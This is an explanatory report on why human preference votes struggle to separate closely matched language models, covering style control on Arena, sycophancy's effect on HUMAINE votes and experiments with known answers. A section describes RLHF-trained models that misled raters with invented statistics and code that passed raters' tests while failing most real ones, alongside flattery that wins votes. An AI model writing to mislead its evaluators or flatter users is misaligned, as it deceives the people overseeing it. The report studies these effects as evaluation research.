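Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked the models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. The next most common metaphor, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%, and some answers gave more than one. Across 12 topics, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, close to the original result. The repetition persists in newer models, but the researchers had no reliable sample of human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river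 since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing an old human habit.

Even a strongly repetitive model can often give other answers if asked differently. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers and a probability for each, which made their creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for a single answer did. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for a list worked about as well. A visitor who asks two models the same plain question therefore compares their most predictable answers, and may see less difference than a more demanding prompt would reveal.

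### Whether the similarity is growing

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared how 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 suggested unusual uses for everyday objects and answered the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*. The average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the first task, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the second.

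The trend appeared whichever model represented each family in the analysis. But pre-training data, model size and other aspects of development also changed over the three years, so the study can't show that RLHF caused the trend. The researchers also reduced each answer, or each whole list of uses, to one embedding, which can miss differences in detail between responses that cover similar topics.

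Qiu and colleagues found that the trend depends on what is measured. They compared one model a year from each of five open model families between 2024 and 2026, using 25 measures of content and style. The table shows how the distance between families' answers changed on some of these measures.

| Feature of the answers | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use of lists | −40% |
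| Density of paragraphs | −22% |
| Overall content, by embedding | −10% |
| Content matched sentence by sentence | +10% |
| Length | +32% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78% |
| Opening lines | +85% |
| Closing lines | +169% |

Answers became more similar in overall content but less similar in detail. This is consistent with Patel and colleagues' result but also qualifies it. For example, two answers about saving money may have similar embeddings because both recommend a budget and an emergency fund, yet give different advice on how large the fund should be.

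Qiu and colleagues also asked eight people to judge how similar 90 pairs of answers were. Meaning affected their judgements most, but form had a separate effect. Their judgements of form were most closely related to lists, paragraphs, headings and length, and only weakly related to the openings and closings that had diverged so much. Some of the features that readers notice most have therefore become more alike, although length has not. The models were mostly small and open, so leading commercial models may have changed differently.

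### Why software can still name the model

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell whether a text was written by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. It was right 97.1% of the time on texts it had not seen in training, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the difference was in how often each chatbot used particular words. Some of the difference remained after another language model rewrote, translated or summarised the texts, so the chatbots must also differ in content.

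A classifier can identify which model wrote an answer with high accuracy by combining many small differences. Suppose two models differ in 100 independent habits, such as using a certain word or ending with a question, and each habit appears in 60% of one model's answers and 40% of the other's. A classifier that uses only one habit is right 60% of the time, but one that combines all 100 is right about 98% of the time, even if the two models give the same advice on every prompt.

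Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern in real answers from 18 current models. Answers from different models were about 1.7 times as far apart as answers from the same model when measured by embedding, 3 times as far apart when measured by the form of their closing lines, and 5 times when measured by their use of headings. A classifier can use all these habits of wording and layout to tell models apart, even when a reader looking for ideas sees similar answers.

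A classifier can use a signature of this kind, such as one model writing "for example" where another writes "for instance", but it doesn't indicate which model is better. The classifier's 97.1% accuracy is therefore compatible with close scores on Arena. It also doesn't show that people can recognise the models, because that depends on what they notice as they read.

### Training a model to have its own character

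Some differences between models are deliberate. Anthropic began character training with Claude 3 in 2024, aiming for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The model ranked its own answers by how well they fitted the traits, and Anthropic trained a preference model on those rankings. The training objective is the same as before, but the company chooses what to reward instead of averaging raters' tastes.

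By the earlier formula, a mild difference in what two companies reward could produce very different response styles. If one company slightly favours answers that challenge the user and another slightly favours reassurance, models that began alike may end up consistently doing one or the other. Qiu and colleagues' stage-by-stage comparison shows that distinctive openings and closings emerge during supervised fine-tuning and that later training can increase the differences. The comparison can't establish whether developers chose those habits or the models picked them up incidentally from the training examples.

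Public votes may reduce such differences. A company that trains its model to challenge users but then selects the version that wins the most votes may discard the trait if voters dislike it. Two companies that set out to give their models different characters could therefore end up with similar ones, although quirks of wording that lose no votes could remain.

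## Analyses of votes: what decides the choice when answers are close in substance

When two answers are about equally good in substance, style affects more of the votes, even if voters care no more about style than they do when the answers differ in substance. Substance means what an answer tells the user and whether that is correct, complete and useful. Style means length, formatting and tone.

### A toy model of one vote

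Suppose a voter compares a plain answer with a polished one. The plain answer is better in substance, but the polished answer's style gives it an advantage of 75 points on Arena's scale. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

P(plain answer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(substance gap − 75)/400))

The formula gives a probability, so chance and personal taste also affect the vote. A vote depends on style if moving the style advantage to the other answer would change the winner, and on substance if moving the substance advantage would. The table keeps the style gap at 75 points and shrinks the substance gap.

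| Substance gap in points | Plain answer wins | Votes that depend on substance | Votes that depend on style | Votes that depend on neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 78.5% | 68% | 11% | 21% |
| 150 | 60.6% | 39% | 18% | 43% |
| 75 | 50.0% | 20% | 20% | 59% |
| 25 | 42.9% | 7% | 21% | 72% |
| 0 | 39.4% | 0% | 21% | 79% |

When two answers differ by 25 points in substance, the more polished answer wins most of the votes against the better one. But style decides only about twice as many votes at the bottom of the table as at the top, and chance decides most of the votes that substance no longer decides.

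The effect of style on a leaderboard depends on whether the same model always has the better style. If two models each have the better style on half of the prompts, the advantages cancel out. If one model has it on every prompt, its score rises by about 75 points, nearly three times the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text board in November 2026.

Real votes show a similar pattern. In a blog post that was not peer reviewed, Liu (2026) predicted the winners of about 98,000 Arena votes separately from the models' overall win rates and from 11 style features, such as word count and hedging. Liu scored the predictions on the same scale that Prolific used for ties, where guessing scores 0.5. Both methods scored about 0.73 for very unevenly matched models. For models whose win rates were within five percentage points of each other, win rates scored 0.53 and style scored 0.585.

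A score of 0.585 is too low to support Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched. In the toy model, a style gap of 60 points between equally good answers would produce the same score. Liu also picked pairs with similar win rates, so win rates were bound to predict poorly in those pairs. Evenly matched models can still give unequal answers to a particular prompt. If the more thorough answer has more paragraphs, a predictor based on style will score better because of a difference in substance.

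### How style control works

LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena at the time, introduced style control in a blog post titled *Does style matter?* (2024). The method adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

log odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headings + γ₃ × lists + γ₄ × bold text

Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, so the same gap in length counts more when the answers are short. A gap of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) gives 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020), but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60).

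The fit estimates the strengths and the four coefficients together. It can separate them because the difference in length between the same two models' answers varies from prompt to prompt. If a model wins more often against the same rival when its answers are longer, the fit attributes the extra wins to length. A model that always writes long answers then loses the points it gained from length.

In LMSYS's August 2024 analysis, the coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. LMSYS had rescaled the features to make these numbers comparable. If it measured them in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would have 1.28 times the odds of winning, which means it would win 56% of votes when the models are otherwise equal. One extra standard deviation of lists would add less than a percentage point.

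The table shows how the ranks of five models changed.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three small models fell and two Claude models rose, while the version of GPT-4o in first place stayed there. In *Polyrating*, a separate analysis of Arena votes, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) also found a large effect of length. They estimated that it was worth about 41 rating points in an average comparison, when only 50 points separated first place from tenth. A model would gain all 41 points only if its answers were consistently longer than its opponents'.

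Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which LMSYS cites as a precedent, applies the same idea to an LLM judge's choices. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, LLM judges favour longer answers by about 48 points, at least as much as people do. They also favour an answer for its position in the pair, by about 38 points, while people hardly do.

In April 2025, Arena tried adding emoji and tone to the features its ranking controls for, using a Google language model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers won 64% of votes against neutral ones. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, winning 54%, probably because some users had asked the model to make fun of them. With the new controls, xAI's Grok 3 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

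In September 2026, Arena's *FAQ* still described style control as extra features in the Bradley–Terry model. But in August 2025, Arena had made the ranking without style control the default on its search board, because style affected votes there differently than in chat.

### Wins on substance and wins on surface

Software can count an answer's words and headings but not measure its usefulness. In the HUMAINE study, people chat with two models side by side. Prolific used LLM judges to score these conversations on 14 features, including how well a model achieved the user's goal, how sycophantic it was and how verbose it was. The June 2026 analysis covers 49,383 decisive votes.

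Prolific counts a vote as a win on substance when the more effective answer won without being more verbose or flattering. It counts a vote as a win on surface when the winner was less effective but more verbose or flattering. Wins on substance were 2.49 times as common as wins on surface (95% interval, 2.39 to 2.60).

The next table gives odds ratios, which show how an answer's odds of winning change when it scores one standard deviation higher than the other answer on a feature. The last column also accounts for each model's overall strength, so it comes closer to the effect of the answer itself.

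| Feature | All votes pooled | Within models |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Within models, an answer that is one standard deviation more sycophantic would win about 53% of otherwise even votes, and one that is one standard deviation better at achieving the user's goal would win 56%. The LLM judges also scored how well each answer's confidence matched its evidence, and the better-calibrated answer was slightly less likely to win (0.91).

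The effect of sycophancy is about 60% smaller within models than in the pooled data. Prolific attributes the difference to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. But weak models lose more often, so their flattery would lower the pooled ratio. For the pooled ratio to be higher, the models that win more must also score higher on sycophancy, yet Prolific reports that the models that rely on flattery are near the bottom of its ranking. Until Prolific resolves this contradiction, the within-model ratio of 1.12 is the safer estimate.

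Flattery can win individual votes without changing the ranking much. When Prolific recalculated the ranking to remove the effects of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the ordinary one. The largest change in the new top ten was Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from fifth to tenth.

These results depend on what the LLM judges could detect. If a participant noticed a factual error that the judge missed, a vote for the correct answer could count as a win on surface. If both missed the error, a vote for the wrong answer could count as a win on substance.

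HUMAINE participants compared two models on four dimensions and also chose an overall winner. In about 42% of decisive votes, the overall winner also won on all four dimensions, or on three with a tie on the fourth. In another 41%, it won on fewer dimensions and tied on the rest. In the remaining 17% or so, the participant preferred the loser on at least one dimension, for example by choosing the friendlier model overall although the other had done the task better. Participants were also slightly less keen to use the winner again after such a trade-off, with a rating of 4.27 out of 5 compared with 4.52 after a clear win. In most votes, therefore, participants reported no conflict between style and substance, though a general liking for one model may have influenced all their ratings.

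### Whether longer answers win

HUMAINE's result for verbosity seems to contradict Arena's, but a third source supports Arena's. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built on votes from users of the company's chat application. In those votes, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of comparisons, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%.

The studies probably measured different things. Arena and Scale AI counted tokens, while Prolific's LLM judges scored verbosity. Prolific says only about 15% of winners were the wordier answer. If that came from a word count, nearly every pair would have a wordier answer, so the shorter one would have won about 85% of the time. That would be a much stronger dislike of length than an odds ratio of 0.96 indicates. The figures are consistent if the judges gave most pairs the same score and noted a difference only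 when one answer was clearly padded. People can prefer an answer with more content and still dislike padding.

The setting may also matter, because HUMAINE participants judge whole conversations, in which long replies can become tiring. Several complained about walls of text from models they still chose for their detail.

Length may also matter less as models converge. In Liu's analysis, the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in close match-ups, while paragraphs and bullet points became more important. Stronger models also wrote more, which probably explains part of the larger figure.

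Applying Arena's regression to HUMAINE's conversations, with length measured in tokens, would show whether the two groups of voters really differ. Only Prolific can do this, because it keeps the conversations private so that developers can't train on them.

### The trend as models get closer

Prolific reports that the gap between the shares of wins on substance and wins on surface features fell from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026. The share of contests that surface features decided rose from 6.6% toward 9%. If both figures are percentages of all contests, wins on substance fell from about 17% to 15%, and the ratio of substance wins to surface wins fell from 2.5 to roughly 1.7. About three quarters of contests would then fall into neither group.

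The toy model predicts this direction of change if the style gap stays the same while the substance gap shrinks. Prolific gives the same explanation, that more contests are near-ties on substance and so small differences in manner decide more of them. It also reports that newer models are no more sycophantic than older ones (the correlation between sycophancy and order of arrival is about 0.01).

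Another possible explanation is that an LLM judge, like a human rater, finds it harder to tell which answer is better as answers improve. The measured gap in substance would then shrink even if the real one did not, and some choices that people made for good reasons would appear to be based on surface qualities. Prolific gives no confidence intervals for the trend, and the models and participants changed over the period. Specialists could check a sample of close contests from each year to see how often the judges had missed a difference in substance.

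### Chat and reasoning versions on Showdown

In the ranking that Scale AI published in March 2026, models that reason before they answer often rank below versions of the same models that answer at once. If voters cared mainly about substance, the reasoning versions should usually rank higher. The table gives the ranks of both versions of five models.

| Model | Chat or non-thinking version | Reasoning version |
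|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 | 14 |

The large gaps are between OpenAI's versions, which differ in more than reasoning. OpenAI tunes the chat version for conversation, and Scale AI ran the reasoning version at its default medium effort. The ranking also marks GPT-5's reasoning version, o3 and o4-mini with an asterisk. In its 2025 report, Scale AI explained that o3 and o4-mini often left out the formatting codes for headings and lists, which probably lost them votes. GPT-5's asterisk may indicate the same problem, but GPT-5.2 has no asterisk and its versions rank in the same order as GPT-5's.

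The Claude pairs are a cleaner comparison because each pair is the same model with extended thinking on or off. The two versions rank close together. In the first Showdown ranking, from September 2025, Opus 4.1 scored 1,094 without thinking and 1,067 with it, so the non-thinking version would win about 54% of votes between them.

Much of that gap came from the statistical adjustment. Showdown controls for loading time as well as length and formatting, and slower answers had tended to win more votes. Controlling for loading time therefore lowers the scores of slow models, and thinking makes a model slower. Before any adjustment, the two versions of Opus 4.1 tied for second place. After an adjustment for loading time alone, the non-thinking version was fourth and the thinking version seventh. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful work. But if slower answers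 won because thinking had improved them, the adjustment removed some of the benefit of thinking.

Voters may also have had little reason to prefer the thinking versions. Only 12.4% of Showdown's prompts were about coding and 4% about reasoning, and most needed no more than a high-school or undergraduate education to answer. Thinking versions did win more often on difficult prompts. On an easy question, both versions can be right, so voters can reasonably choose the friendlier or clearer answer.

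HUMAINE offers some evidence that people also mark reasoning models down for their manner. LLM judges gave these models' answers top marks for helpfulness and completeness, but participants ranked the models in the bottom half. Prolific describes them as careful and clinical. The LLM judges may simply like that manner more than people do.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model. Its launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, cited an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version". That score put Meta second on the leaderboard, but the version people could download was a different one.

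Arena's operators published more than 2,000 comparisons involving Meta's customised Maverick model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. AiNews reports that Meta said it had optimised this version for "conversationality". The operators then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

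Style control accounted for only a little of this. The Decoder reports that it lowered the experimental version from second to fifth, still far above the downloadable one. The experimental version may also have been better in substance, or its appeal may have come from features that style control left out. Those features probably included tone and emoji, since the experimental version was among the models that dropped when Arena also controlled for them.

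*The Leaderboard Illusion* opens with Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Style control is vulnerable to the same problem, because a developer who knows that Arena corrects for headings and length can train a model to be chatty and enthusiastic instead.

Under its 2026 policy, Arena now requires a developer that offers a model on the site before release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the version the public will get. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The rule ensures that users can get the model that voters liked, but voters may still have preferred it for reasons other than its substance.

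### Whether style counts as quality

Controlling for style can remove something users value. Numbered steps make assembly instructions easier to follow, and an anxious person may need a patient tone as much as the facts. LMSYS accepted this when it introduced style control, saying there is no one-dimensional answer to whether a model that is accurate but terse is better than one that is less accurate but well presented.

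Controlling for style removes real merit when the same choice makes an answer both longer and more useful. Suppose two models solve mathematics problems equally well, but one explains its steps, which makes its answers one unit longer on Arena's measure. If voters respond as the 2024 coefficient predicts, that model wins 56% of votes and leads by 43 points. Style control removes the entire lead, which is right if the extra text is padding but wrong if students need the explanation. LMSYS gives step-by-step explanations as an example of this problem.

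Measuring substance separately helps, but someone still has to decide what counts as substance. Prolific treats engagement and attention to the user's situation as parts of quality, partly because they predict wins even after adjustment for how well the answer achieved the user's goal (odds ratios 1.23 and 1.17). Sycophancy also predicts wins after the same adjustment, but Prolific counts it as a distraction, noting that it has almost no correlation with achieving the goal (0.04). That low correlation isn't enough to justify the distinction, because a kind manner might also be uncorrelated with achieving the goal and still be worth having. The objection to flattery is that it can mislead people about their work or plans, which odds ratios don't measure.

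Someone choosing a model for customer service could reasonably use the uncorrected ranking, because customers will see the formatting and tone too. A company that puts the model's output into its own templates would find the corrected ranking more useful. Which ranking suits a student depends on whether the longer answers teach more.

Researchers could test that directly by giving randomly chosen students the same solution with and without the explanation, asking which they prefer, and then setting them a similar problem. If students prefer the version with the explanation but it doesn't help them solve the new problem, style control correctly removes the explanation's advantage. In 2024, LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, though preference votes alone would not show whether readers had learned more.

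## Experiments with known answers: when raters choose wrongly

A trial that gives students a new problem compares their preference with whether they solve it, which doesn't depend on taste. Votes alone don't provide this check. If voters split evenly between two answers, only someone who knows the right answer can tell whether they missed an error or there was none. Researchers therefore use tasks whose results can be checked, such as reading questions with an agreed answer, programs that must pass a set of tests, and factual claims that a specialist can look up.

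Raters can go wrong in two ways. They may see no difference where one exists, or they may prefer the worse answer.

### How missed errors change a win rate

Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B 80%. A rater compares their answers to each question and notices an error, where there is one, with probability d. If the rater notices an error in only one answer, they pick the other. Otherwise they toss a coin. A noticed error then costs the model that made it half a vote on average, so

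B's win rate = 1/2 + (0.30 × d − 0.20 × d)/2 = 1/2 + 0.05 × d

| Errors that raters notice (d) | B's win rate | Gap in points | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55.0% | 35 | about 1,050 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 17 | about 4,200 |
| 25% | 51.25% | 9 | about 16,800 |
| 10% | 50.5% | 3 | about 105,000 |

Even raters who catch every error give B only 55% of votes, because both models are right on at least half of the questions. If raters catch one error in four, B's lead falls to 9 rating points, close to the 7 between the top two models on Arena's text board in November 2026. Models that close in rating could differ by ten percentage points in accuracy.

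Raters could avoid much of this loss by calling a tie whenever they noticed no difference. If d were 25% and errors were independent, B would win about 61% of the decisive votes, although 88% of all comparisons would be ties. But HUMAINE's participants called an overall tie only 10% of the time, so people who notice no error probably still pick a winner for some other reason.

The result reverses if B's errors are much easier to spot. B might make plain slips in arithmetic, for example, while A invents plausible citations. With separate detection rates for the two models, the formula becomes

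B's win rate = 1/2 + (0.30 × d_A − 0.20 × d_B)/2

B wins fewer votes than A once raters are more than 1.5 times as likely to notice B's errors as A's. If they notice 60% of B's errors and 30% of A's, B wins 48.5% of votes. After about 12,000 votes, A, the less accurate model, has a 90% chance of a statistically significant lead.

### Imitation models that raters liked

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found that ratings can make a weak model look much closer to a strong one than it is. They fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

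The researchers were surprised by how good the answers looked, so they ran tests with answer keys. These covered exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), facts from Wikipedia (Natural Questions) and programming (HumanEval). Training on the general ChatGPT conversations didn't improve accuracy on any of the three, and sometimes lowered it. Adding more conversations didn't help, but starting from a larger model did.

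The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When the researchers asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, ChatGPT and an imitation model both opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's list was mostly correct and the imitation model's was wrong throughout, but both answers would look competent to a crowd worker who doesn't know the subject.

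The 70% includes ties, so if half of all comparisons were ties, ChatGPT would still have won 60% of the rest. The crowd workers judged different prompts from those in the tests, and the researchers had removed coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. The study therefore doesn't measure how many errors each rater missed. The imitation models also deserved part of their high rating, because they followed instructions far better than the models they started from.

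Imitation can transfer a narrow skill. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in Natural Questions, its accuracy on that test approached ChatGPT's. But if companies train on general conversations from each other's models, their models may sound alike before they are equally capable.

### Errors behind assertive wording

A model's wording can make some errors harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves.

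| Style of answer | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column shows at most the share of errors that crowd workers found, because some of the answers they marked as wrong may have been correct. They had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, yet they reported the fewest errors in the style that had the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their rates could be off by about ten percentage points. The difference between their rate and the crowd workers' rate is therefore uncertain for cautious answers, but it is larger for ordinary and assertive answers.

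These figures are enough to reverse the ranking in the earlier example. If model A, which is right 70% of the time, writes assertively and raters notice 9% of its errors, while model B writes cautiously and they notice 57%, then B, the more accurate model, wins only about 46% of votes and ends up 30 rating points behind.

Raters may also notice an error without letting it affect their choice. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors and a separate group score the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria mattered to them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

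Raters may also judge accuracy from their general impression of an answer. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed crowd workers an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant but also as less factual, even though changing the prompt does not affect whether the answer's statements are true.

### Approval that rose without accuracy

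Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF can make errors harder to catch. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers paid more for correct judgements.

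The raters saw answers from a 7-billion-parameter model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version wrote them. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model built for that task and another with one built on Arena votes. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

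| Task and reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for the task | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the raters in the first row ended up doing worse than chance. They hadn't become careless, since they used their full three minutes on both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version than on those from the original (558 seconds against 540).

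The trained reading model's argument for one wrong answer included precise but invented economic statistics, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. In one programming example, the trained model's tangled code passed every test that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but its clearer structure made its mistake easy to find, so the rater could reject the better program.

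With the Arena-based reward, raters withheld approval from 53% of the original model's wrong answers and 30% of the trained model's. The ratio of these rates is 1.8, above the 1.5 at which the less accurate model overtakes the more accurate one in the worked example. For programming, the ratio was about 1.35, so the more accurate model would stay narrowly ahead. The comparison is rough because Wen and colleagues asked people to judge one answer at a time and counted "not sure" as withholding approval.

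### An objection to the training experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that flaws in the training setup produced much of this effect. They found that the training code cut the reading passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model received no passage. A model that can't find the right answer, and whose reward doesn't depend on finding it, can improve its score only by sounding convincing.

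They reran the reading experiment with the Arena-based reward, this time with the full passages and a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

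Wen's team defended the limited information as realistic, since people who supervise models often can't read everything either. That is true of many raters, but the paper had presented its setup as standard RLHF without mentioning the cuts. The critics repeated one of the three experiments and none of the human evaluation. They also found that the code had truncated roughly a third of the programming problems, but didn't test how much this affected the results.

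The objection weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it matters less for conclusions about raters. Whatever led the models to write those arguments, attentive people with three minutes and the passage in front of them approved about two thirds of the wrong answers. Wen and colleagues also trained versions rewarded only for correct answers, and these misled raters far less often.

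### Experts judging newer models

The models in these three studies date from 2023 or earlier. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, so raters have fewer errors to miss, but the remaining errors may be harder to find. More recent studies mostly rely on experts, whose judgement replaces an answer key when the work is too open-ended to have one.

*EuroExec* (2026) tested six leading models on difficult business decisions, with answers averaging about 7,500 words. Two specialists graded each answer using a general rubric and a checklist for that question, and also ranked the answers by preference. In a further blind test, they graded a human expert's answer as if a seventh model had written it. It met 94.9% of the checklist and had an average rank of 1.76. The researchers conclude that the models fall short of expert judgement, so specialists could still see a difference in quality.

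Finding it took around five hours per question. Wen and colleagues estimate that a public voter may spend about a minute. Ranking six answers to a question gives 15 pairs, so even if every pair counted as an independent vote, collecting the 1,050 votes in the first row of the error-detection table would take 70 questions, or about 350 hours.

In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), experts found at least one incorrect or misleading statement in 37.2% of the models' answers about life-cycle assessment, the study of a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. The rate ran from 25% for the best models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Rates such as 62.5% and 55.5% suggest that experts reviewed only eight or nine answers from some models. With five flawed answers out of eight, the 95% interval runs from about 24% to 91%,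 so the order of the models is very uncertain.

Neither study had ordinary raters judge the same answers. The studies show that experts can find faults in recent models' work, but not how many of those faults ordinary raters would miss. An experiment could measure this by collecting ordinary raters' votes on pairs of answers that experts had already checked, then repeating the vote with more time allowed.

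Experts and answer keys can be wrong too. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 cases in which GPT-4o or o3-mini disagreed with people's labels, and attributed a significant portion of them to mistakes in the labels. Correcting only those labels would overstate the models' accuracy, because people and models may have made the same mistakes in cases where they agreed. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) rechecked 100 human judgements about research papers and found 26 wrong, although all 100 had passed a quality check.

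### Help for raters and what it costs

Where an answer key exists, it is the simplest aid for raters. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), native speakers of eleven languages reviewed 179 answers to questions with a numerical solution, with the correct solution in view. They agreed on whether an answer was right, but much less on why the model had failed. Raters can therefore use a key to tell which of two answers is correct, but it may not show them which contains the more serious mistake.

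Tools for checking help only if raters have time to use them well. Hosking's crowd workers could search the web and Wen's students could run code, but both groups still missed many errors. Neither study had a comparison group without the tool, so we don't know how much the tools helped. Even with more time, Wen's students might have missed some errors, because running a program reveals only the faults the rater thinks to test for.

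Another approach is to have a language model point out possible errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques of code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, so they knew which bugs a critique should find. CriticGPT found substantially more of them than contractors paid to review the code, who had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per review. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

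The researchers also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. They used a simpler version that wrote one critique per answer instead of searching for the best of several. Where it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated answers first rated flawless without seeing critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

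The difference between 6% and 24% overstates how much a critique helps a rater. The 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse than the rest. A fairer test would give a second group of raters the same flagged answers without the critiques.

CriticGPT also produced many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but made more false claims. Contractors who worked from a model's critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They made fewer false claims than the model alone, but more than contractors working alone.

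False alarms make it harder to tell the models apart, just as missed errors do. If raters wrongly fault a correct answer with probability f, B's margin in the worked example becomes 0.05 × (d − f). Suppose critiques raise d from 30% to 60% and f from 5% to 20%. The margin then grows from 0.0125 to 0.02, and the number of votes needed falls from about 16,800 to about 6,600. If f rises to 35% instead, the margin stays at 0.0125, so the critiques don't reduce the number of votes needed.

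One safeguard is to have people confirm every error that a model flags. In *JuICE* (2026), two native speakers marked cultural and linguistic mistakes in each answer, and a language model flagged others they might have missed. The researchers kept a flagged error only if both speakers agreed it was a mistake. This removes many false alarms but also discards real errors that either speaker fails to recognise.

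Confirming the errors a critic reports can't recover the ones it misses. A critic that is better at finding one model's mistakes than another's can widen the difference in detection rates that lets a less accurate model win. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but add consistent ones of their own.

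## Comparisons of rating methods: what separates close models better

To separate two close models, a researcher can collect more votes or try to make each vote more informative. The second approach includes choosing different prompts, letting raters run the answers, asking about one quality at a time, and using a language model as the judge. These methods also change what the comparison measures.

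### Discriminating power

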